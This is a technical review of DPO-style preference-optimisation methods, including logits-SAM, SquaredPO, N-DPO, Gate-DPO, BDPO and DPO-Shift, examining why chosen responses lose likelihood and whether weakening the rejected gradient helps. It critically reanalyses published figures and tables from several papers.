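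This restates the earlier account more than it replaces it. The vector $\eta He$ is simply the first-order change in the probabilities, and dividing entry $k$ by $p_k$ gives back $\eta(p_k + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2)$ for any bystander. But the new form makes it easy to see what SAM does. The residual now becomes

$$\big(I + \eta H - \eta\tilde\rho H^2\big)\,e, \qquad \tilde\rho = \rho/\lVert e\rVert,$$

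so growth slows most in the directions of high curvature.

For a rejected response, raising the loss means making that response *more* likely. SAM therefore raises the response's probability slightly before computing the update that lowers it, which is like doing extended fine-tuning within a single step. In the four-output example with $\eta = 1$ and $\tilde\rho = 0.5$, both far larger than in practice, the final probabilities are (0.778, 0.195, 0.025, 0.002) with SAM and (0.794, 0.181, 0.023, 0.002) without it. The probability of output 2 falls by 0.055 instead of 0.069.

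Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps with $|\rho|$ proportional to $\sqrt{|\eta|}$, the probability of the most likely competing output grows no faster under SAM than under ordinary gradient descent. They also prove that the rejected output's probability falls no faster, but only if all outputs other than the rejected one and its top competitor together have less than about a twelfth of the rejected output's probability. A rejected token with probability 0.01 in a vocabulary of many thousands will rarely meet this condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, since the four-output example violates it and still shows the slower fall. Neither result treats the chosen and rejected updates together.

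For language models, Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, a version they call *logits-SAM*. It recomputes the logits from stored hidden states but needs no second backward pass through the model, and it adds 2–3% to training time. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the probability of chosen responses rose, that of rejected responses fell more slowly, and that of the most confident responses stopped rising.

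It is unclear whether curvature explains this, because the best values of $\rho$ were small, between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. If the hidden state has norm 100, a perturbation with $\rho = 10^{-4}$ moves the logits at a position by at most 0.01 in total. In the four-output example, that would slow the growth of the sharpest direction by about 0.3%. Unless hidden states have far larger norms, the theory predicts a much smaller effect than the one reported.

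They also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On test prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. The percentages match whole numbers of prompts out of 65, which would make the difference between the two DPO runs three prompts. DPO also lowered the refusal rate far less than in the original experiment, so this was an easier test. Combining logits-SAM with CHES filtering gave a refusal rate of 87.7%, compared with 78.5% for filtering alone.

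### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the problem from which DPO comes. Its penalty for leaving the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one member of a family

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

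with $f(t) = t\log t$. Other choices of $f$ lead to the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta f'(t_{y^+}) - \beta f'(t_{y^-}))$. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that, for smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is $-\infty$, convex or not.

Their second condition concerns displacement. The normalising terms cancel in DPO's loss, and they show that the same loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty counts only responses that appear in the data. In that problem, suppose $f$ has its unique minimum at some $t_0 \le 1$ and at least one unseen response has a reward as high as those of the seen ones. Every optimal solution then satisfies

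$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \le t_0\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for every response in the data, including the chosen one. For KL, $t_0 = 1/e$. Cutting a seen response to 37% of its reference probability *lowers* the penalty, and the freed probability can go to unseen responses at no cost. Pipano and colleagues therefore call $f$ *displacement-resistant* if its minimum lies at 1 or above.

They prove that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it is weaker than its name suggests. With $t_0 = 1$, the inequality still caps the chosen response's probability at its reference value. That probability is no longer forced to fall, but it still can, and nothing makes it rise. The result also describes optimal solutions, which training may never reach.

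Their own choice, *SquaredPO*, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. In log-ratios the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sq}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r^+e^{-r^+} - r^-e^{-r^-}\big]\Big),$$

and differentiating puts a factor of $(1-r)e^{-r}$ on each gradient. Pipano and colleagues explain the protection by the exponential, which strengthens the pull on a chosen response as it falls. But it strengthens the push on the rejected one too, and by more if that response has fallen further. At $r^+ = 0$ and $r^- = -2$ the factors are 1 and 22, the opposite of attenuation.

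Early saturation appears to limit the damage. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $r^+ = 0$, the weight on the rejected gradient rises from 0.05 to about 0.43 near $r^- = -1.9$, then falls to a hundredth of its starting value by $r^- = -3.4$. Under DPO, $r^-$ has to fall by 53 log units before the weight shrinks that much. Tracking the overlapping pair numerically to that point shows the chosen response losing about 0.9 log units, compared with 4.1 under DPO. SquaredPO therefore resembles IPO, but with a soft stop instead of a target. In the running example its gradient is already effectively zero, so it would not raise the chosen response's probability again.

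Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 34.7% of the time, and preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.0% of the time. SquaredPO therefore protected against overtraining, though a model that had barely changed would also score about 50%.

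### Conserving the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues add a term that keeps the combined likelihood of the two responses where it started. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ the geometric means of the token probabilities, as in SimPER, the regulariser is

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\Big(\log\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2, \qquad P = s^+ + s^-.$$

Im and colleagues' *N-DPO* adds this to a length-normalised DPO loss. Their argument concerns the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO. Because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1, they reason that the constant implied by the rewards should also stay at 1, and that DPO lacks the information to keep it there. They cannot sum over unseen responses, so they conserve only the part of the sum that comes from responses in the data.

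They support this with an illustration and a gradient analysis rather than a theorem, and the argument from the constant to the regulariser is loose. The softmax keeps the full distribution normalised whatever the loss does, but there is no reason for two particular responses to keep their combined share of probability, and a sum of geometric means is not such a share. Suppose $s^+ = 0.40$ and $s^- = 0.05$, and training lowers $s^-$ to 0.01. Keeping the sum constant requires $s^+ = 0.44$, which raises the log-probability of a 200-token response by 19 nats. If the starting values were reversed, lowering $s^-$ from 0.40 to 0.36 would require $s^+$ to rise from 0.05 to 0.09, a gain of about 118 nats.

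The gradient shows more plainly what the term does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{R} = \frac{2\lambda}{P_\theta}\log\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}}\Big(\frac{s^+}{|y^+|}\,g^+ + \frac{s^-}{|y^-|}\,g^-\Big).$$

If the total has fallen, gradient descent raises the likelihood of both responses, which strengthens the upward push on the chosen one and cancels part of the downward push on the rejected one. This also attenuates the rejected response's gradient, but the cancelled part is proportional to $s^-$, so it is largest for rejected responses that are still likely under the model. Gate-DPO instead weakens the push on improbable ones.

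Im and colleagues add that improbable tokens dominate the correction, because the gradient of a token's log-probability contains a factor of $1/p$. But the softmax cancels most of that factor, so a token with probability $10^{-7}$ gets only slightly more gradient at the logits than one with probability 0.05.

Their measurements suggest that a few tokens matter a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. They also use this pattern to explain why DPO can improve answers despite displacement. N-DPO moved these extreme values much closer to zero, left the overall distribution of token changes much as it was, and kept the likelihood of the chosen responses near its starting level throughout training.

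## Does attenuation raise the likelihood of chosen responses?

In almost every published comparison, chosen responses end up more likely when the rejected gradient is weaker. The reason is less clear. The usual rationale is that attenuation avoids pushing down rejected responses that are already improbable, but the benefit might come from weakening the gradient on rejected responses in general. Mouiche and Bahi supply most of the numbers because they ran several rival methods on the same model and data.

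### One small model, many methods

They trained a supervised fine-tuned Pythia-410M with each method on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They then measured how much the log-probability of each response in a fixed held-out set had changed since supervised fine-tuning, without having the model generate any text.

| Method | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|
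| DPO | −11.90 |
| DPO after extended supervised fine-tuning | −12.20 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 |
| IPO | −0.95 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence gate | +1.17 |
| Gate-DPO, token gate | +1.30 |
| Gated IPO | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| Gated DPO-Shift | +1.23 to +1.58 |
| Gated Cal-DPO | +1.5 to +1.6 |

In a 100-token answer, DPO's log-probability change of −11.90 lowers the typical token's probability by about 11%, and the sequence gate's +1.17 raises it by about 1%. So the gates prevent a large fall, but they leave chosen responses roughly as likely as they were after supervised fine-tuning.

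Cal-DPO does almost as well without a gate. It looked much worse in the first version of the paper, where the likelihood change for chosen responses was −2.06, compared with +3.88 and +4.45 for the two gates. Mouiche and Bahi had run Cal-DPO with $\beta = 0.001$, which sets its targets for the two log-ratios to +500 and −500. In the revision they used $\beta = 0.1$, as in the original Cal-DPO code, so the targets became +5 and −5, and the likelihood of the chosen responses rose. The poor setting probably explains most of the earlier deficit. The first version also reported that the sequence gate made IPO's result worse (−1.95 instead of −0.95), whereas the revision reports an improvement.

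### Larger models

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the comparison on four models and two datasets, and the likelihood of chosen responses rose in every gated run. Results varied far more in the ungated runs. With ordinary DPO, the change for LLaMA-7B was −0.06 on the Anthropic dialogues and +1.13 on UltraFeedback, so a gate had almost no displacement to prevent.

These two results don't show that larger models are immune to displacement. The loss weight suggests that LLaMA-7B had barely begun to separate the pairs, so it had little chance to displace anything. Its average weight under DPO on UltraFeedback fell by only 5.0% over the first 4,500 examples, which corresponds to a margin of about 1 log unit at $\beta = 0.1$. Pythia-410M's weight on the Anthropic dialogues fell by 43.5%, which corresponds to a margin of about 9. Yang and colleagues did see displacement on UltraFeedback in Llama 3-8B,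 a model of similar size to LLaMA-7B, which gave the chosen responses in the test set a lower average log-probability after DPO than before.

In the first version of their paper, Mouiche and Bahi observed that gating helped most where DPO's results were worst. Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback went from −6.24 with DPO to +8.43 with gating, a gain of 14.67, while LLaMA-7B on the Anthropic dialogues gained only 0.67. They interpreted this as evidence that the gate adapts to the severity of the problem. But the gain is the gated result minus the DPO result, so a worse DPO result automatically enlarges it. Any method whose results vary less than DPO's would show the same pattern, and attenuating by a constant factor might well be such a method.

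They also noted that the gated 410-million-parameter model raised the likelihood of its chosen responses more than the ungated LLaMA-7B did, and suggested that better control of gradients could reduce the need for scale. But both numbers are changes from each model's own starting point, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better.

### Constant factors, bounds and margins

DPO-Shift found similar evidence on larger models, where chosen log-probabilities rose as Yang and colleagues lowered the constant factor. They trained on both UltraFeedback and Capybara-preferences.

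Their plots also show that, after supervised fine-tuning, many chosen and rejected responses in the UltraFeedback test set had log-probabilities close to zero, which means the model was almost certain to produce them. DPO drastically reduced the number of these responses and increased the number in some less likely regions. A whole response can have a log-probability near zero only if it is short or almost completely predictable. Log-probabilities can therefore differ widely between kinds of answers, and an average such as −11.90 does not show whether a method keeps the short, confident ones likely.

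Cho and colleagues tested BDPO under much harsher conditions in their 100-epoch Qwen runs, with a learning rate 100 times the one Mouiche and Bahi used. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Under BDPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term, the chosen log-probability rose and the rejected one fell. The likelihood term, with a weight of 1, drove the chosen probability towards 100%. BDPO and DPO-Positive moved both log-probabilities much less.

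This is good evidence that BDPO avoids DPO's failure during long training, but weak evidence about new prompts. The curves follow the model through training, and a model that sees the same pairs 100 times can raise their likelihood by memorising them. BDPO's lower bound on the average chosen log-ratio also rules out a large fall on the training pairs as long as the loss improves. DPO-Positive succeeded too, so the experiment does not show that weakening the rejected gradient works better than supporting the chosen response.

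A toy experiment by Cho and colleagues separates those two approaches slightly. They trained a network with two layers of 32 units on preferences for four prompts, each with four possible responses. DPO-Positive stopped the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but barely raised them. On one prompt the probability stayed almost exactly at its reference value, as expected from a penalty that switches off at that value. BDPO and the likelihood term clearly raised the probabilities of the chosen responses.

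Cho and colleagues also tracked $\log(\pi^+ + \pi^-)$, the log of the two responses' combined probability, in the Qwen runs. It declined under DPO and stayed high under BDPO, and they took the decline as a sign that probability was moving to responses outside the data. For long responses, however, this quantity is almost identical to the log-probability of the more likely response. If the two log-probabilities are −100 and −110, the combined value is −99.99995. The plot therefore mostly repeats the curves for the individual responses. The two responses also hold so little probability together that moving it elsewhere would barely change the rest of the distribution.

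Huang and colleagues found that ACPO raised chosen reward more than DPO-Shift did on the image-and-text model InternVL3, but this result is also hard to interpret. ACPO always attenuates at least as much as DPO-Shift and can attenuate much more, so the larger rise could come from the extra attenuation, whether or not ACPO applies it to the right pairs.

### An unstable baseline

The largest reported effect, an increase from −11.90 to above +1, depends on a DPO baseline that Mouiche and Bahi measured several times with quite different results. The table shows the experiments, all on Pythia-410M, that report DPO and both gates at their default thresholds.

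| Experiment | DPO | Sequence gate | Token gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, main table | −10.05 | +3.88 | +4.45 |
| First version, threshold sweep (2,000 examples) | −6.70 | +0.52 | +0.68 |
| Revised version, main table (about 5,000 examples) | −11.90 | +1.17 | +1.30 |
| Revised version, threshold sweep (5,001 examples) | −4.84 | +3.50 | +3.93 |

The last two rows are troubling. Mouiche and Bahi describe the revised sweep as directly comparable with the main table because both use 5,001 training examples and five epochs. The DPO runs should then be equivalent, yet they differ by 7.06 log units. The gated results differ by 2.33 for the sequence gate and 2.63 for the token gate, so a constant offset cannot explain the discrepancies. Mouiche and Bahi do not explain them.

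The two experiments may have scored different responses. The paper defines the chosen figure in the main table as an average over the original chosen answer and rephrased versions of it, while the sweep may have used only the originals. But the paper defines the main table's margin on the original pair, and that margin exactly equals the reported chosen change minus the reported rejected change. This would be a coincidence if the chosen figure included rephrasings and the margin did not. A different checkpoint or set of prompts would also explain the gap.

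The main table may combine runs from different times. The rows for IPO and for DPO after extended fine-tuning are identical to two decimal places in both versions of the paper, while those for DPO, Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO changed. If Mouiche and Bahi reran only some methods, a change in their setup between versions would affect only those methods' rows.

More runs would help to settle this, but the paper reports no training seeds or error bars, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. If the 7-unit gap were ordinary variation between DPO runs, the standard deviation for a single run would seem to be about 5. That seems high for an average over many held-out responses, which is one reason to suspect a difference in setup. Either way, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In all four rows, DPO is below zero and both gates are above zero, and the gates' advantage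 ranges from 7.2 to 14.5 log units. The positive results in all eight combinations of model and dataset also support this direction.

### What the loss weight can explain

A weaker rejected gradient could protect the chosen response by reducing the squeezing effect or the overlap between the two gradients. Gate-DPO also keeps the loss weight $c$ higher for longer, which strengthens the push towards the chosen response. But $c$ is positive and multiplies the whole first-order change in the chosen response's log-likelihood, $\eta c\,(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - a\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle)$, so a higher $c$ can enlarge a rise or a fall but cannot turn one into the other. If ordinary DPO is lowering the likelihood, the reversal has to come from $a$, and the larger weight can then amplify the rise. This argument is not conclusive, because in a full training run $c$ also determines how much each pair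 counts relative to the others, but it makes the loss weight unlikely to be the main cause of the rise.

The logs allow a rough estimate of the amplification. After the first 4,500 examples on Pythia-410M, the average loss weight was about a third higher under the sequence gate than under DPO, so the pull on chosen responses was also about a third stronger. If that count refers to examples processed, it covers less than a fifth of a five-epoch run. The weight at the end of training can be estimated by putting the average changes from the main table into the formula for $c$, with a gate of 0.65, the middle of the range that Mouiche and Bahi logged for the sequence version. This gives a remaining weight of about 38% under DPO and 71% under the gate, which makes the pull on the chosen response almost twice as strong under the gate.

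By the same estimate, the rejected response's gradient has 0.65 times the gated loss weight, or about 46% of the starting value, compared with 38% under DPO. Surprisingly, then, the average rejected response may receive a slightly stronger push by the end of training than in the DPO run, where it has already fallen much further. Responses whose gates are nearly shut do receive a much weaker push than the average. But if the estimate is roughly right, the main change for the average pair was in the balance between its two gradients.

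Gating made the average loss weight fall faster in only one setting, LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback. The chosen responses still gained probability in the gated runs there, so the loss weight does not have to stay high for the chosen response to become more likely.

### Squeezing, overlap or extra supervision

Some other measurements support squeezing as the explanation. In the main experiment, the model's most likely responses gained 5.85 log units under DPO, while chosen, rejected and unrelated text all lost probability. The gates largely stopped this concentration of probability. Unrelated text, such as a sentence about chicken stock after a question about horseshoes, has little in common with the rejected answer, so its fall is hard to attribute to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. It may still depend on some of the same parameters as the rejected answer, so a more general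 kind of overlap remains a possible explanation.

Overlap between the two responses in a pair should make the likelihood of the chosen response fall most when the responses are similar, and attenuation should help those pairs most. Yang and colleagues measured inner products that show overlap is common, but they measured them in a single supervised model before preference training. Mouiche and Bahi do not break down their results by similarity. Sorting the held-out pairs by CHES, the similarity score of Razin and colleagues, would show whether the gates mainly help pairs with similar responses.

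Another explanation does not depend on either mechanism. As with DPO-Shift, any attenuated update combines a DPO step with a supervised step on the chosen response, in proportions of 65% and 35% when $a = 0.65$. Supervised steps raise the likelihood of the text they train on, so the chosen response should have a higher likelihood than under DPO.

In one example that Yang and colleagues take from UltraFeedback, the question asks the model to select female or male, and the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." Under DPO, the two gradients cancel and the pair has no effect. If the rejected gradient is multiplied by 0.9, a tenth of the chosen gradient remains, so training raises the probability of "Female." even though the pair contains no information about which answer people prefer.

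Almost any method that shifts the balance towards the gradient from chosen responses should make those responses more likely, so a rise in their likelihood is poor evidence for any particular account of why DPO fails. Keeping good answers likely may still be useful in itself.

### Whether the gate has to be selective

Mouiche and Bahi argue for attenuating only in low-probability valleys mainly by contrasting Gate-DPO (+1.17 or +1.30) with DPO-Shift (−10.60). They conclude that applying the same schedule to every pair does not solve the problem.

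The comparison would be fair if the two methods attenuated by similar amounts on average. Both gates averaged roughly 0.65 over training, so the natural control is a constant factor of about that size. Mouiche and Bahi do not state which factor or schedule their DPO-Shift baseline used. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the factor close to 1, which would attenuate far less than the gates.

A crude calculation suggests that this could account for the whole difference. Suppose that the chosen change depends only on the average factor, and depends on it linearly. DPO, at a factor of 1, gives −11.90, and the sequence gate, at about 0.65, gives +1.17. Each reduction of 0.01 in the factor then raises the chosen change by about 0.37 log units, and DPO-Shift's −10.60 corresponds to an average factor of about 0.965. A schedule that increases from 0.93 to 1 has that average and is close to what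 Yang and colleagues advise. The straight line is only a guess, because nobody has measured the values in between, but if it is roughly right, the published result for DPO-Shift is about what one would expect even if selectivity made no difference.

The sweep over the gate's steepness $\alpha$ comes closer to a real test, although Mouiche and Bahi present it only as a check on robustness. The token gate is $\sigma(\alpha(s - 0.005))$, where $s$ is the probability that a tenth of the rejected tokens fall below. Steepness determines how differently the gate treats different responses:

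| Value of $s$ | Gate at $\alpha = 10$ | Gate at $\alpha = 90$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

At $\alpha = 10$ the gate is close to a constant factor of one half for most responses. About 47% of the examples activated the token gate, and if activation means that $s$ was below the threshold, all of them had a factor between 0.49 and 0.50. The factor reaches 0.60 only if nine tenths of a response's tokens have a probability above 0.045, which is probably uncommon for a small model on open-ended dialogue. Yet this nearly flat gate raised the chosen likelihood about as much as a sharply selective one did, with the change staying between +3.71 and +4.19 over the whole range of $\alpha$ from 10 to 90.

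The threshold sweep also fits poorly with the idea that the damage is local. In the first version, with 2,000 examples, the sequence gate did best at a threshold of 0.10 and succeeded only between 0.08 and 0.15. In the revision, the chosen change kept rising with the threshold, from +3.50 at 0.10 to +5.13 at 0.15 and +5.79 at 0.20, the highest tested. A response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.15 is hardly in a valley, but attenuating such responses still helped. This would be expected from the supervised part of the update, and the same reasoning, taken to its limit, would favour removing the rejected gradient altogether. Chosen likelihood therefore cannot be the only basis for setting the threshold.

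One result favours selective attenuation. After extended supervised fine-tuning, the sequence gate barely activated, yet it reduced the fall in chosen responses from 12.20 to 5.42. On the straight line above, an improvement of 6.78 would require an average factor of about 0.82, which seems too low for a gate that is rarely active. Much of the original fall may have come from a few pairs that the gate strongly attenuated, as the local account predicts. But this is a single comparison, and the improvement is slightly smaller than the unexplained gap between the two DPO baselines.

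Deng and colleagues found better evidence that the choice of target can matter. In their reinforcement learning tests, sparing selected tokens helped correct answers more than sparing random ones. But they selected the tokens by gradient conflict, so the result doesn't show whether low probability is a good signal for choosing them.

A suitable control for Gate-DPO would take little compute, since the main experiment needs only a small model and about 5,000 pairs. One run could use a constant factor equal to the average gate. Another could compute the gates as usual and then shuffle them among the pairs in each batch, which keeps their average and spread but breaks the link with probability. With a batch size of four, the shuffle would also have to include gates stored from recent batches. Both controls should keep the factor inside the sigmoid, so that the loss weight can respond as it does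 with the real gate, and each would need several seeds. If the real gate raised the likelihood of chosen responses clearly more than the shuffled one, low probability would be a useful signal for attenuation. Dutulescu and colleagues ran a similar uniform control for their token weights, but they compared benchmark scores rather than the likelihood of chosen responses.

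## What attenuation gives up: separation, suppression and ordinary DPO behaviour

The rejected gradient also helps to separate the two responses, so weakening it should reduce that separation somewhat. Mouiche and Bahi gave little weight to this drawback in the first version of their paper. They wrote that in their toy classifier the gate acted only below the threshold, "leaving normal optimization unaffected", and stated as a corollary that Gate-DPO never amplifies the gradient on a rejected response. In the revised abstract they are more guarded, and describe the gate as limiting excessive suppression and delaying the saturation of the loss, both of which depart from ordinary DPO.

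The corollary fails because it treats the two gradients as having the same loss weight $c$. Gate-DPO's weight is larger whenever $r^- < 0$, as the revised paper acknowledges. For a pair with $r^+ = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a gate of 0.65, which is about the average in the paper's runs, Gate-DPO initially pushes the rejected response down 65% as hard as DPO does. Once $r^-$ falls below about $-16$, Gate-DPO pushes harder than DPO would at the same $r^+$ and $r^-$.

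### What a method could leave intact

A method could preserve DPO in several senses. It could keep the full rejected gradient on informative pairs, keep the chosen gradient, keep the same optimum, or reduce to DPO at some setting.

ACPO can most clearly be said to keep the full rejected gradient, although in practice Huang and colleagues lose part of it by capping the factor at 0.95. Nearly every method here puts its factor inside the sigmoid, which changes $c$, so the chosen gradient keeps its direction but rarely its size.

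The optimum is harder to keep, and it matters most when annotators disagree. If 70% of them prefer response A to response B, DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the margin equals $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, which is a margin of 8.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. At that point, the comparisons that A wins push it up with a total weight of $0.7\times0.3\,\beta = 0.21\beta$, and the comparisons that it loses push it down with the same weight, so the two cancel. The pushes on B also cancel.

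Attenuation breaks this balance. A constant factor leaves a net upward push on both responses, and with a gate the remaining push can favour the wrong response. Suppose A is fluent and B is improbable, with factors of 1 and 0.076. The pushes on A still cancel, but B, which most annotators rejected, keeps a net upward weight of about $0.19\beta$, ignoring the change in $c$. When each pair has a single label, the problem arises only between similar pairs with opposite labels.

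For pairs that always carry the same label, DPO has a degenerate solution that just drives the rejected response's probability to zero. BDPO rules this solution out, but Gate-DPO keeps it because its gate has a floor above zero and $-a\,r^-$ can still grow without limit.

### The methods compared

The table uses the running example, with $r^+ = -5$, $r^- = -20$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a geometric-mean token probability of 0.05 in the rejected response. The number in brackets is the absolute weight on the rejected gradient, which is 0.0182 under DPO. "Negligible" means the method only rearranges quantities that DPO already computes.

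| Method | What triggers attenuation | Factor in the example | Limit that recovers DPO | Extra settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | Nothing, always on | 0.90 (0.0193) | $f \to 1$ | $f$, or a schedule | Negligible |
| MinorDPO | Rejected response below its reference probability | 0 (0) | None | None | Negligible |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Fall from the reference probability | $2\times10^{-9}$ (about $10^{-10}$) | $\lambda \to 1$ | $\lambda$ | No measurable increase |
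| ACPO | Margin above a target that grows with length | 1 (0.0182) from 15 tokens in total | $\delta \to \infty$, while $r^- < 0$ | $\delta$, and two clamp limits in practice | Negligible |
| BPO | Rejected response has fallen further than the chosen one has risen | 0 (0) | None | $\alpha$ | Negligible |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | Low geometric mean | 0.076 (0.0045) | $\tau \to -\infty$ | $\tau$, $\alpha$ | Below 5% |
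| Gate-DPO, token | Low 10% quantile | 0.44 to 1 (0.018 to 0.020) | $\tau \to -\infty$ | $\tau$, $\alpha$, quantile | Below 5% |
| CW-DPO | Low geometric mean | 0.50 (0.0189) | $\ell \to -\infty$ | $\ell$, $\kappa$ | Negligible, plus a supervised stage |
| AdaDPO, 200-token responses | Chosen response has gained on the rejected one | 0.93 (0.0188) | None, but equals DPO at the first step | Cap on the ratio | Negligible |
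| GAW-PO | Rejected token's gradient aligned with chosen ones | 0.49 on average (0.0187) | None | Probe size, number of average directions | About 63 GPU-hours before a run of about 40 |

In this state, only four of the ten rows (MinorDPO, BDPO, BPO and the sequence version of Gate-DPO) substantially weaken the absolute push on the rejected response. The other six leave it about as strong as DPO's, or slightly stronger, and mainly strengthen the pull on the chosen response, so they give up the balance between the two gradients more than the suppression itself.

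BDPO's training time is the best documented. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with BDPO and with DPO, and each run took 6 hours and 10 minutes.

No ordinary setting of Gate-DPO reduces it to DPO. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ to zero does not switch the gate off, because the factor is then $\sigma(50s)$, which is 0.92 in the running example and only 0.51 for a response with $s = 0.001$. The threshold would have to be about −0.1 to keep the factor above 0.99 on every response.

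### How often the gate intervenes

In the first version of their paper, Mouiche and Bahi found the gate active on roughly 10% to 35% of examples across three models and two datasets. In the original threshold sweep, which used 2,000 training examples, the rates at the default settings were 31% for the sequence gate and 39% for the token gate. In the revised sweep, which used 5,001 examples, the rates were about 40% and 47%. The increase would make sense if more rejected responses become improbable as training goes on.

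Despite these rates, the logged gate values show that at most half of the pairs train as they would under DPO. In the sequence runs, the median factor was about 0.7 to 0.8 early in training and declined later. Under the gate formula, a factor in that range corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.12 to 0.13. The typical rejected response therefore starts just above the threshold of 0.10, so the threshold falls near the middle of the data rather than isolating a small group of extremely improbable responses.

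The token version departs further from DPO. If "active" means that the quantile is below the threshold, the active 47% of examples have factors between 0.44 and 0.50. The logged average factor was 0.58 to 0.69, so the inactive examples must average between 0.65 and 0.91. The gate therefore noticeably reduces the relative weight of even the rejected responses it classes as informative.

The first version gave a different figure for the token gate, an effective rejected gradient of 27% of full strength. This cannot be an average gate value, because the gate's minimum is 43.8%. The 27% may have been the size of the reduction.

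### Separation and suppression

The next table shows the downsides of attenuation in the main experiment, which trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogues. All values are changes since supervised fine-tuning, in log units.

| Method | Margin | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
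| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | +8.48 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | +8.90 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

The gates reduce DPO's margin by about 40%, from 14.45 to 8.48. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the chosen response's predicted win rate from 81% to 70%.

Suppression falls by more than separation, because part of DPO's suppression only offset the drop in the chosen response's probability. A loss of 26.35 log units makes a response about 280 billion times less likely, and a loss of 7.31 makes it about 1,500 times less likely. For a 100-token answer, these losses lower the typical token's probability by 23% and 7% respectively. Neither model is likely to reproduce that exact answer, so the difference matters mainly for other answers that contain the same mistakes.

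The loss of suppression looks smaller once unrelated text is taken into account. Under DPO, unrelated text lost slightly more probability than the rejected responses did, so much of DPO's suppression was indiscriminate. Rejected responses fell by 5.9 log units more than unrelated text with the sequence gate, and by 3.7 more with the token gate, so by that measure both gated models suppressed them more than DPO did.

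These results need caution because the responses in each group differ in length and predictability, and both affect how far a summed log-probability can fall. The unrelated group also includes scrambled sentences and random words. A chatbot doesn't need to keep these likely, and they are a poor proxy for good answers missing from the data.

Some of the protection also comes from separating the pairs less. IPO's margin matches the sequence gate's to two decimal places, which allows a direct comparison. IPO reduced the fall in unrelated text from 27.55 to 7.82, about three quarters of the gate's improvement. The remaining quarter is better evidence for gating itself, although the IPO result may come from an earlier set of runs.

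A smaller margin at one value of $\beta$ need not be permanent either, because lowering $\beta$ lets the margin grow further before the loss saturates. DPO's weight drops to a hundredth of its starting value at a margin of about 53 when $\beta = 0.1$, and at about 2,650 when $\beta = 0.002$. Dutulescu and colleagues report that DPO degraded sharply as they lowered $\beta$, while GAW-PO stayed stable and often improved. If gated methods also tolerate a low $\beta$, a developer could recover separation by lowering it. Mouiche and Bahi used $\beta = 0.1$ for every method, so their results don't show how a gated model behaves when its margin matches DPO's.

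### When rejected responses become more likely

The average change in the rejected responses' log-probability varied widely between models:

| Model | DPO | Sequence gate | Token gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −26.35 | −7.31 | −7.60 |
| Qwen-0.5B | −30.47 | −6.37 | −6.25 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −10.45 | −1.58 | −0.77 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.88 | −0.41 | +0.08 |

On Qwen1.5-7B, the token gate left only 7% of DPO's suppression in log units, and the average rejected response lost about half of its probability. On LLaMA-7B, the average rejected response became about 8% more likely than before preference training. Its likelihood also rose slightly on LLaMA-7B when the token gate was combined with DPO-Shift (+0.10) and IPO (+0.02).

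This can happen when the gradients overlap. As in the earlier pair, the rejected response rises along with the chosen one whenever $a$ is below $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle/\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. If this ratio is 0.7, for example, DPO lowers the rejected response, but setting $a$ to 0.6 raises it. The margin still grows if the chosen response rises faster.

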